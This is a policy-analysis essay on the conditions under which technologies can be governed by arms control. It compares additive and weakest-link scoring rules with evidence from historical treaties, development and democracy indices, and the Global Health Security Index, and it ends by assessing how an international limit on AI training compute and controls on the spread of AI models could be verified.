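Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, compare the failed freeze with SALT I and attribute the same change to better satellites instead. Vaynman and Volpe reply that in a 1971 estimate American analysts relied on physical differences between the rockets and said little about improved satellites. Both accounts can be true, since a silo reassures a rival only if the rival can see it, but they imply different scores. A change in the rockets would make the technology more governable, while better satellites would make the observers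 more capable, which neither trait in the study measures.

Space technology moved in the opposite direction. Early satellites did a few specialized jobs, and American officials were confident they could spot a weapon in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans strategic weapons there, has no verification provisions. From the 1970s, crewed spaceflight centered on space stations and other civilian craft that could perform many kinds of rendezvous. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses began using them for shipping and surveying.

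Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way for Moscow to check that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought the information they revealed could create "an unacceptable risk."

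Worsening relations between the superpowers don't seem to explain why the anti-satellite talks failed. The first round stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same governments signed SALT II in June of that year. In 1987, as the last round began, they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles. General hostility and the number of parties were therefore much the same for the weapons they limited and the weapons they did not. The comparison can't rule out that one side wanted to keep its anti-satellite options more than its missiles.

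There can also be restraint when a treaty fails. On Scharre and Lamberth's account, both sides held back from anti-satellite weapons anyway. In the dead zone, treaties may therefore fail more reliably than tacit regimes do.

Nuclear technology shows that a technology can be governed despite a low grade on distinguishability. The route to a bomb overlaps with a civilian energy program until the last stage, and American officials knew by the 1950s that only inspectors with full access to the plants could tell the two apart. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left states free to produce bomb-grade material if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that the purpose was peaceful.

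Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept such close inspection because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use the agency's inspectors for industrial espionage against nuclear firms, but they raised no wider security concern. They also thought inspections would give the Soviets less reason to attack by showing that Bonn was not building a bomb.

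### The gap between too little monitoring and too much

Coe and Vaynman explain these cases with a formal model of the trade-off between transparency and security that Lamberth and Scharre quote. In it, one state can arm in secret and another can respond by arming or going to war. Both would be better off with a deal, because they would not lose resources to arming and conflict.

Let S be that saving, which is also the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded, G the gain from success, and k the cost of trying. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, the arming state will comply only if

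[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the expected loss from cheating. A cheater forfeits the reward if monitors catch it before its effort succeeds, or if the effort succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known. The right side is the expected gain. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 2, G = 12 and k = 0.2, the right side is 1, and the deal holds only if τ is at least 0.44. Monitoring has to be better when there is more to gain from cheating, so if G rises to 16, τ must be at least 0.67.

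Monitoring also has an upper limit. Inspectors who get close enough to catch cheating may learn where the host is vulnerable, and past some point the monitoring state would do better to exploit that knowledge than to keep the deal. If G is 12 and this point comes at τ = 0.6, any level of monitoring from 0.44 to 0.6 supports an agreement. If the host's secrets are so exposed that the limit comes at 0.3, no level does. The upper limit applies only to monitoring that needs the host's cooperation, so if satellites and spies alone reach 0.44, the states can do without inspectors.

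Distinguishability affects how much monitoring an agreement needs, and integration affects how much the host can allow. When military use is easy to recognize, satellites and spies or a light inspection may be enough. When a technology is niche, the host can safely allow much closer inspection. Either trait can therefore make an agreement possible, and if a technology has neither, there may be no workable agreement. The necessary condition seems to be a level of monitoring that satisfies both sides, and either trait can help meet it, much as either members or paid agents can do the monitoring in Ostrom's institutions.

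The model's strongest result is that if monitoring revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This follows from the assumptions that two states both stand to gain and that neither domestic politics nor a third party interferes. Because the model assumes that actor numbers and consensus are favorable, it can't be used to show that verifiability matters more than either.

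The case studies show that the size of the gap depends on more than the technology. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. Iraq had suspended them by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The security office that had concealed the weapons programs also guarded him, and he lived in the palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had also penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections that a secure government might have tolerated were dangerous for his, even though other states had agreed to limit the same kinds of weapons.

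Negotiators can also widen the gap by designing monitoring that discloses less about the same weapons. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities "anytime, anywhere," but later concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. For the INF Treaty, American experts devised a sensor at a single factory that showed whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing details of permitted missiles.

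A more drastic option is to ban the civilian version too. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers between the wars could have banned all mechanized vehicles, and then would not have needed to distinguish tank factories from truck factories. The harm to the civilian economy may have ruled that out.

### Which scoring rule the pattern fits

The comparison of rules excludes the three episodes in which the only controls were those victors imposed on a defeated country. Of the remaining 26 episodes, 19 ended in an agreement. A technology gets one point for being distinguishable and one for being niche.

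A strict joint-necessity rule, which requires both points, passes only two episodes and wrongly rejects 17 that produced agreements. A rule requiring at least one point passes 21 episodes and misclassifies four: early firearms, early rockets, hypersonic vehicles and the Biological Weapons Convention.

| Rule | Episodes passed | Correct out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Both traits required | 2 | 9 |
| At least one trait required | 21 | 22 |
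| Distinguishability required, niche status ignored | 15 | 22 |

Adding up points for the two traits gives the same results as requiring both if the pass mark is two points, and the same results as requiring at least one if the pass mark is one point. The record is inconsistent with strictly requiring both traits, but it can't be used to distinguish a sum from a rule that accepts either trait.

Finer grades could separate the two rules. Suppose one technology scores 0.5 on both traits and another scores 0.8 on one and 0.1 on the other. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.45, so an averaging rule with a pass mark of 0.5 passes only the first. A rule that takes the higher of the two scores ranks the second technology above the first. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that the higher-score rule will often give the better result, since one strong trait can be enough to open the gap, but the data contain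 no such scores.

In the table, requiring distinguishability alone also predicts agreement as well as requiring at least one of the two traits. All 15 distinguishable episodes ended in agreement, compared with three of the six that were niche but not distinguishable. If a weighted sum gave distinguishability 0.7 and niche status 0.3, with a pass mark of 0.5, niche status would never change the result. The evidence for treating the traits as substitutes is therefore the nuclear, chemical and early biological agreements. That evidence is stronger if early firearms and hypersonic vehicles are excluded, which may be reasonable because Vaynman and Volpe think other factors made limits unattractive in those cases. Requiring at least one trait is then right in 22 of 24 episodes, and requiring distinguishability is right in 20.

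The consistency measure from qualitative comparative analysis gives a similar result. Of the 19 agreements, 15 covered distinguishable technologies (a consistency of 0.79) and five covered niche ones (0.26), so neither trait reaches the 0.9 usually required for a necessary condition. Having at least one of the two traits reaches 0.95, and the only exception is the Biological Weapons Convention.

### How firm the dead zone is

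That figure depends on a few disputable grades. Chemical weapons have a niche military role, but the chemical industry is everywhere in the civilian economy. The study classifies chemical technology as niche, on the grounds that military secrets matter most to governments. Airships have the same mix of low military and high civilian use, but the appendix classifies them as integrated, while noting that the choice makes little difference in their case. The choice matters much more for chemical weapons, because counting them as integrated would put them in the dead zone, along with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspections and which Lamberth and Scharre rank among the most effective agreements. The dead zone would then have two agreements in six episodes, and the consistency of "at least one trait" would fall to 0.89.

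The appendix's grade for fixed-wing aircraft is also questionable, but changing it would strengthen the finding. The appendix treats these aircraft as distinguishable from 1903 to 2020. Coe and Vaynman, however, report that between the world wars governments thought civilian planes and factories could quickly be turned to military use, and that the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft partly for that reason. Counting interwar aircraft as a separate episode would put another failure in the dead zone.

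The episodes are also not fully independent. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited aircraft, helicopters and armored vehicles together, so one successful negotiation supports several entries in the table. In addition, whoever grades a technology already knows whether states agreed to limit it, which could bias the grade. The study guards against this by citing intelligence estimates written at the time, which is reassuring for rockets and satellites.

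Vaynman and Volpe's main outcome is narrower than governability. They study the obstacles that states faced in designing agreements, but states can overcome those obstacles and sign a treaty that later collapses, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did.

The study deliberately leaves out other causes, including consensus and the number of actors, and notes that the effect of technology may vary with the number of parties and the balance of power. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman, who co-wrote the study, argues that uncertainty created by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can open the way to arms control. An analyst who used only the two traits would miss such opportunities.

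### Whether AI belongs in the set

Vaynman and Volpe end by predicting that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges." They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the source code, so checking that purpose would require access to the systems' inner workings. They also expect AI to become part of so many weapons and products that states would refuse this access. Together, these two traits place AI in the dead zone.

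AI in general is not among the 24 technologies, and the study's rules would exclude it because they leave out technologies that enable other weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology. The appendix lists semiconductors and high-performance computers, which AI depends on, as examples of excluded technologies and grades both as indistinguishable and integrated. Particular weapons that use AI could qualify, just as the study leaves out information technology but includes cyber weapons. An armed drone that picks its own targets would presumably count as a drone, and drones have been in the dead zone since 2006.

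Excluding these technologies was cautious, because states have never seriously tried to limit most of them and adding them would have filled the dead zone with easy confirmations. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states did not try because restraint would have brought little benefit. But as a result, the data include no enabling technology that rivals badly wanted to limit and could not. If governments came to see large benefits in restraining AI, the absence of a semiconductor treaty would be weak evidence about their chances.

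The forecast is also more absolute than the evidence supports. Elsewhere in the article, Vaynman and Volpe deny that technology determines outcomes, and one of their five dead-zone episodes produced a treaty, though a weak one. The record supports low odds for an AI treaty that resembles past arms control, provided that AI is both hard to distinguish and hard to inspect safely. That condition may not hold if monitors could watch chips and data centers instead of source code, and the 24 cases can't settle whether they could.

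For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behavior instead of limits on what states may build or own. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 similarly covered only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is far easier to observe than laboratory work. They acknowledge that with such rules, other states can respond only after the damage is done.

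## How scoring rules performed in forecasting and in country indices

Lippert's 22 agreements and Vaynman and Volpe's 29 episodes are too few to show whether a sum or a minimum predicts better. Psychologists, who have had far more cases, have compared simple scoring rules with expert judgment since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject. Their results are the best argument for adding points.

### Sums against expert judgment

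A linear model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results. In a "proper" linear model, the researcher chooses the weights that best fit known outcomes, usually by regression. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, examined "improper" models, whose weights are chosen by intuition, chosen at random or set equal.

In one of Dawes's examples, faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 psychology graduate students in 1969. He predicted the ratings from the students' entrance test scores, their college grades and the selectivity of their colleges. The admissions committee's judgments correlated 0.19 with the later ratings, though that comparison covers only 23 students. A regression's predictions correlated 0.38 when he tested them on students whose data had not been used to set the weights. Putting the three predictors on a common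 scale and weighting them equally gave a correlation of 0.48.

The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in the five studies that Dawes summarizes.

| Prediction | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
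| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time. Even random weights did at least as well as the judges, as long as each predictor counted in the right direction.

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing which factors to look at and judging whether each one predicts a better or worse outcome, but bad at combining those factors. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of patients' biopsies and then rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the 193 patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' codes did.

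The exact weights also matter less than one might expect. If two predictors X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the totals correlate at 0.93, so the weights matter even less. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the totals correlate at only 0.50.

That last case may apply to past regimes. Dawes notes that predictors tend to be negatively related among the students a university has accepted, presumably because a committee overlooks a weakness only when the applicant has other strengths. Governments that signed an agreement despite poor monitoring probably wanted the limits badly, so verifiability and consensus may be negatively related among regimes that exist, which would make the choice of weights matter more.

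Regression weights are also noisy when there are few cases. Dawes says a regression needs 15 or 20 cases for each predictor before its weights beat equal ones on new data. The results in the table fit this, since regression won clearly on the psychiatric diagnoses, with 861 patients and 11 predictors, and lost on the Illinois grades, with 90 students and 10 predictors. By Dawes's ratio, an analyst with three conditions would need 45 to 60 past regimes, and one with Tucker's five traits would need 75 to 100. Lippert had 22 agreements for four conditions. Anyone who adds up governability scores therefore has good reason to weight them equally.

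Later writers have mostly agreed with Dawes. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook 2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who judged that equal weights are likely to predict new cases as well as regression weights and that more recent research went further. The philosophers Bishop and Trout review half a century of studies in which very simple formulas were often more reliable than experts. Both sources summarize existing research and report no new tests.

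### When one factor can veto the outcome

Dawes compared sums with judges and with other sums, but never with a rule that takes the lowest score or requires a minimum score on each item. His results are strong evidence for using an explicit rule instead of an overall impression, but much weaker evidence that the rule should be additive. For graduate admissions, he assumed that strengths should offset weaknesses, observing that most judges would want good grades to make up for a lower test score.

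The ellipse experiment comes closest to testing a sum against a different kind of rule. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value from its size (i), eccentricity (j) and grayness (k), using the formula ij + jk + ik. Although the formula multiplies the factors in pairs, an equally weighted sum of the three correlated 0.97 with the true values. But no single factor in this formula is necessary for a high value, since eccentricity and grayness can still produce one when size scores zero.

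If three conditions are independent and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a simple sum of the scores correlates 0.96 with the ellipse formula, 0.85 with their product and 0.77 with their minimum. Even 0.77 is high compared with most of the figures in Dawes's table. But if the pass mark for the average is 0.5, a veto on any technology scoring below 0.3 on at least one condition would reject 39 percent of those that pass on their average. So if the weakest-link rule is correct, an additive score can rank technologies fairly well and still misjudge many of them.

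Dawes defended his use of correlations by arguing that most social choices are comparative, such as choosing among students, bullets or airport sites. Tucker's advice to deal with certain technologies first was also comparative. But a government deciding whether to open negotiations on a single technology needs to know whether a regime would work at all, and a high correlation does little to show where to set the pass mark.

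Dawes also suggests weighting predictors equally when nobody can yet measure the outcome, such as an applicant's eventual "professional self-actualization." An analyst scoring a new technology is in a similar position. But Dawes's figures come from tasks with known outcomes, and the method requires knowing whether each predictor raises or lowers the outcome, whatever the values of the others. Delegation fails that requirement in Lippert's data, where its effect depended on whether great powers were rivals.

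### Indices that limit compensation

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) scores countries on health, education and income in its Human Development Index. Until 2010 it used the arithmetic mean of the three. According to the encyclopedia entry *Human Development Index*, UNDP switched to the geometric mean in that year's report, so a high score on one measure makes up less for a low score on another.

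UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain how the Human Development Index converts each indicator into a score between 0 and 1, based on where it falls between two fixed "goalposts." For life expectancy these are 20 and 85 years, so Benin's 60.8 years gives (60.8 − 20) ÷ (85 − 20), or 0.628. Income enters as a logarithm because each extra dollar adds less than the last to what people can do.

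The table applies both rules to Benin and to two countries from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), using data for 2023.

| Country | Health | Education | Income | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.883 | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.800 |
| Kuwait | 0.929 | 0.695 | 0.958 | 0.861 | 0.852 | 0.695 |
| Benin | 0.628 | 0.396 | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.515 | 0.396 |

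Kuwait is ahead of Türkiye on the arithmetic mean but just behind on the geometric mean, because its adults have spent only 7.6 years in school. The change is small, and Benin stays in UNDP's lowest category, below 0.550, under either rule. The choice of rule matters much more for a profile with a score near zero, such as that of the jet-engine powder.

UNDP still uses a plain average inside the education score, which combines adults' schooling with the schooling that children can expect. According to its technical notes, UNDP accepts "perfect substitutability" there because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to get every child into school. Like Goertz and Mahoney, UNDP allows substitution within a dimension and restricts it between dimensions.

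Our World in Data's *Electoral democracy index* describes another compromise, used by V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem scores each country on freedom of association, clean elections, freedom of expression, elected officials and suffrage, and then calculates

index = ½ × (weighted average of the five scores) + ½ × (product of the five scores)

The average lets a high score on one component partly offset a low score on another, while the product penalizes a country for its weakest component. V-Dem (2026) still lists an additive and a multiplicative part under the index.

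A country with no suffrage has a product of zero, so its index must be below 0.5 however good its other scores are. An index of 0.5 or more therefore requires a score above zero on each of the five components. Small weaknesses across all the components also lower the product. A country with 0.9 on everything gets an index of only about 0.75, because the product of its five scores is 0.59. Under V-Dem's formula with three equally weighted conditions, the powder would start at 0.34, reach 0.38 after a year of diplomacy and 0.44 after a year of work on sensors.

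International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization, scores different attributes of democracy separately and chooses not to combine the scores into one, as its *GSoD Indices Technical Procedures Guide* (2026) describes. An analyst could publish a technology's profile in the same way, which would make a score of 1 for verifiability hard to miss. But governments deciding whether to negotiate would then be combining the scores in their heads, which Dawes found people do badly.

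UNDP and V-Dem are defining human development and democracy, so UNDP can decide, for example, that wealth should not make up for illiteracy. A governability score is a forecast, and whether a strong consensus makes up for poor monitoring depends on how regimes succeed in practice. The formulas chosen for these indices are not evidence about that.

### Averaging grades

In a 2002 review, the political scientists Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen concluded that no single democracy index dealt satisfactorily with defining democracy, measuring it and combining the measurements. One recurrent mistake is to treat grades as quantities. Skaaning, Gerring and Bartusevičius sort democracy indices by whether their scales are binary, ordinal or interval. Low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, in which the grades have an order but the distances between them are unspecified, and an average depends on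 those distances.

Under Tucker's method, which grades technologies on five traits, the ranking can depend on how the grades are turned into numbers. A technology with three highs and two lows can rank above or below one with five mediums.

| Technology | Average if high = 3, medium = 2, low = 1 | Average if high = 3, medium = 2, low = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Three highs, two lows | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Five mediums | 2.0 | 2.0 |

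Both conversions keep the grades in order. To prefer one, the analyst needs a reason to think that the step from low to medium is as large as the step from medium to high, or twice as large. A low grade for verifiability might mean that monitors would catch almost nothing, in which case the step from low to medium could be the one that matters.

The weakest-link rule avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the grades. The first technology's lowest grade is low and the second's is medium, whatever numbers stand for them. The rule does require grades to mean the same thing across conditions, so the analyst must be able to say, for example, that a low for actor numbers is as bad as a low for verifiability.

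Unlike the average, the geometric mean needs a meaningful zero. UNDP justifies setting its zero for life expectancy at 20 years by noting that no country in the twentieth century fell below that. Governability scores have no comparable basis for a zero. The powder's 1 out of 10 for verifiability became 0.1, and its geometric mean was 0.42. If 1 had been the lowest mark available, the same grade would have converted to 0 and the geometric mean would also have been 0, while the average would have fallen only from 0.60 to 0.56.

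Dawes's work partly supports averaging grades. If modest changes in weights barely alter a ranking, modest changes in the spacing between grades usually won't either. This helps when ranking many technologies, but it helps little in a close case or when a grade of "low" might mean that no regime can work.

### The Global Health Security Index

Few composite scores are ever clearly tested, but the COVID-19 pandemic tested the Global Health Security Index within months of its publication. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the index in October 2019. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their preparedness for epidemics.

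The index is a weighted sum in layers. It combines answers to 140 questions into 85 sub-indicators, then 34 indicators, then six categories: prevention, detection, response, health system, commitment to international norms, and risk environment. According to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, a study of African countries, immunization accounts for 19.5 percent of the prevention score and biosecurity for 16.1 percent. The United States ranked first overall with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while the average country scored about 40.

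Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared the index scores of 36 wealthy countries with their COVID-19 performance up to May 15, 2020. They ranked each country on cases and deaths per million people, tests per thousand people and the share of patients who had recovered, and averaged the four ranks. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the index, came first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, so countries that scored higher on the index tended to do worse.

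The Global Health Security Index would have done no better if it had scored each country by its lowest category score instead of adding the categories together. Under that weakest-link rule, the United States still comes first, with 73.8, and New Zealand comes 29th of the 36 countries, because it scored only 36.7 for detection. The correlation with Abbey and colleagues' ranking is −0.38. Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman (2021), in *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, criticize the index for assuming that its parts contribute additively. They ask whether, for example, wide public compliance can reduce the number of intensive care beds a country needs. In *Alternative Global Health Security Indexes for Risk Analysis of COVID-19*, Chang and McAleer recalculated the index with geometric and harmonic means. According to Kaiser and colleagues, Chang and McAleer saw some promise in the index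 but stressed how much its categories differed, with response and detection having the largest effects.

The measure of performance had problems too. In Abbey and colleagues' data, New Zealand's recovery rate is 124 percent, while the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Spain and Norway all have rates below 1 percent. Those figures can't show how many patients recovered. Abbey and colleagues concede that the rate depended on when the outbreak began and was of limited use, but it makes up a quarter of their ranking, which is itself an equally weighted sum.

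Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher COVID-19 death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, the expected direction. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* suggests a reason: better-prepared countries counted their deaths more fully. The study found a slightly positive relationship between the index and reported deaths 300 days after a country's first case. After adjusting for incomplete data and the age of the population, it found that a 10 percent higher score went with a death rate about 10 percent lower, though the uncertainty range extended to no difference.

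A lower death rate doesn't show that the index measured preparedness. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 59 countries' scores on the 2021 edition of the index with their excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the expected number. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Within advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship was weaker and mostly not statistically significant. Advanced economies averaged 58 on the index and emerging ones 47, so much of the apparent success came from the index separating richer countries from poorer ones. Of the six categories, only detection and risk environment had a significant relationship with excess deaths. A governability score could likewise appear to succeed if, say, the technologies that scored high were those that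 states cared little about.

Two scoring systems can agree with each other and still fail to predict outcomes. The Global Health Security Index has a correlation of 0.82 with the Joint External Evaluation, the World Health Organization's measure of preparedness, according to *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*. Yet in the first half of 2020, both correlated only weakly with COVID-19 deaths, and higher scores went with more deaths. Two expert panels that agree about a technology may likewise be making the same mistake.

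Some critics may be judging the index against a purpose it never had. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* describes the categories as a way to help countries find weaknesses and strengthen their health security. The index's makers said they wanted to show gaps in capacity and raise the political will and money to fill them, and they warned that no country was fully prepared. On this view, the index measured the capacity governments had, which they could still fail to use. Kaiser and colleagues accept that leaders' choices mattered but think it wrong to put all the blame on politics, since the index was presented as covering the relevant facts. They add that users look at the overall ranking. In February 2020, President Trump cited it as proof that the United States was ready.

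If leadership was the missing factor, no way of combining the six categories could have accounted for it. Changing how a technology score combines its conditions also can't help if the score leaves out the decisive factor, as Lippert's four conditions may have done for Minsk.

Anyone testing a governability score would also have to say in advance what counts as the outcome and when to measure it. For example, a high score for missile defense would have looked correct while the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was in force, but wrong after the treaty collapsed.

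## What is known about AI's verifiability, actor numbers and consensus

Scoring whether AI can be governed requires first choosing the rules that would govern it and defining success. Two possible regimes are useful to consider together because they cover different stages of a model's life cycle.

Under Regime A, the US and China would each prohibit AI training runs above an agreed size. Training fits a model to data, and analysts measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The regime succeeds if neither country can carry out a forbidden run without the other finding out in time to respond.

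Regime B is worldwide control over the spread of capable models. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run it. Under regime B, all states would prevent anyone without permission from acquiring the most dangerous models, whether by buying, stealing, downloading or training them. The regime succeeds if only a few actors have those models.

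### Checking a limit on training

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
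| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Regime A belongs in the fifth row, which changes most. The ratings are based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can split training among many small data centers with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work.

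A rival can photograph a data center from orbit and estimate its power use, but it can't reliably see what the chips are computing, so the host has to cooperate. Harack and colleagues propose a way for the host to prove that it followed the rules without handing over its secrets:

1. Devices in the data center's network, or security features that some leading AI chips already have, produce a "commitment" for each piece of data and code. A commitment is a short string that lets the host prove later that it has not swapped the data, without revealing the data now.
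2. Both sides inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously, so that no data bypasses these devices.
3. The host sends the encrypted data to a neutral data center that both sides built and guard. Computers there check that it matches the earlier commitments.
4. Programs in the neutral center, including tests that the other side keeps secret, check whether the computation broke a rule. Only the result leaves the building.

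Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install the network devices in as little as several months. New features on the chips would take years and might require firms such as Nvidia and Huawei to take part. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The network devices can be made with older manufacturing methods, so rival states could make them together. But Harack and colleagues also say the cost and difficulty of using the devices at scale are uncertain, and that most AI computation will remain unverifiable without political will.

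In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a stricter version of regime A that would extend to other countries. Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and they think developers are not on track to make it safe before someone builds it. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

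Enforcement would start with AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. The coalition would gather the chips in monitored facilities, track new ones from the factory, and check whether each facility was running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because the chips are expensive and specialized and frontier training takes thousands of them.

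Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if it started today, while Harack and colleagues say that states can't yet verify rules on data-center computation. Scher also contributed to the Harack report, so neither group is likely to have overlooked the other's evidence. The two groups probably disagree because they ask monitors to prove different things. A broad halt needs only a fairly crude check, and Scher and colleagues accept that their inspections may leak sensitive information. Harack and colleagues want states to be able to prove compliance with detailed rules even inside secret facilities.

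### When better monitoring reveals more

Daley thinks better monitors could make an agreement harder to reach. His test case is milder than a ceiling, because the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them but could still carry them out.

To check a declared run, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data moves between them. From this information, a rival could work out how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. AI tools that are better at spotting a forbidden run would also be better at drawing these conclusions, perhaps years later from stored records. The host therefore shares less, the monitoring state becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the host grows more worried.

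In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Daley argues that better analysis can lower the upper limit on monitoring. He proposes "filterability," meaning that the monitoring system itself should separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the host check what it collected. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would work for large-scale AI training against a hostile state.

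If the scheme of Harack and colleagues worked as planned, only the test result would leave the neutral center, which would answer much of this objection. They concede that no real system will be perfect. Even with a perfect one, the United States and China would have to decide how much doubt to accept, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1963 over the number of inspections for a test ban.

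Daley also warns that a ceiling on training compute could become less effective. He thinks training compute is defensible to monitor for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination that are hard to hide. But some models gain abilities by doing more computation while they answer, without a new training run, and a developer could divide a run among several companies or countries. Better algorithms also get more capability out of the same number of operations. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in less than seven years, so a fixed ceiling would gradually stop preventing what it was meant to prevent.

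### Checking who has a model

Regime B would have to detect the copying of a file, which may leave no trace outside the building where it happens. The closest comparison in the Harack report is with cyberweapons. Harack and colleagues think states can't make robust agreements about creating them because anyone can develop and stockpile them in secret. In their ratings, sharing knowledge and chips has a similar problem. States can verify such a transfer now, but the sender has to accept the risk that the recipient will misuse what it receives, and five more years of work would reduce that risk only slightly.

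A supporter of regime B could propose that monitors look for use of a model instead of possession. Serving a model to millions of people takes a data center, and the scheme for checking computation covers running models as well as training them. Monitors might therefore catch a company that offered a forbidden model to the public, even if they missed the theft.

A small group using an AI model privately would be harder to catch. The most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, as Harack and colleagues note. Exempting weaker hardware would leave a significant share of AI work outside the rules, at least at first, but including it would mean monitoring gaming computers.

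Timing also matters more under regime B than under regime A. Daley says that a regime that discovers a forbidden run only after developers have trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." Under regime A, the other government could still respond to a late discovery by starting its own run or ending the deal, but under regime B the model file may already be in places that no government can reach.

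### Who has to comply

The number of actors depends partly on where the negotiators set the ceiling. The table shows how long a run would take if each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible round figure for a recent AI chip, and no efficiency were lost when many chips shared the work.

| Size of run (FLOP) | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 28 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |
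| 10²⁴ | 116 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 32 years | 3 years | 116 days |

Under a ceiling of 10²⁶, only an organization with thousands of chips could break the rule in a reasonable time. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴, a group with a hundred chips could break it in four months, and one with a thousand could do so between two monthly inspections. Lowering the ceiling to keep up with better algorithms therefore increases the number of actors who must comply and makes violations easier to hide. MIRI's lower threshold of 10²², above which runs would need approval, would cover anyone who could use a hundred chips for just over a day.

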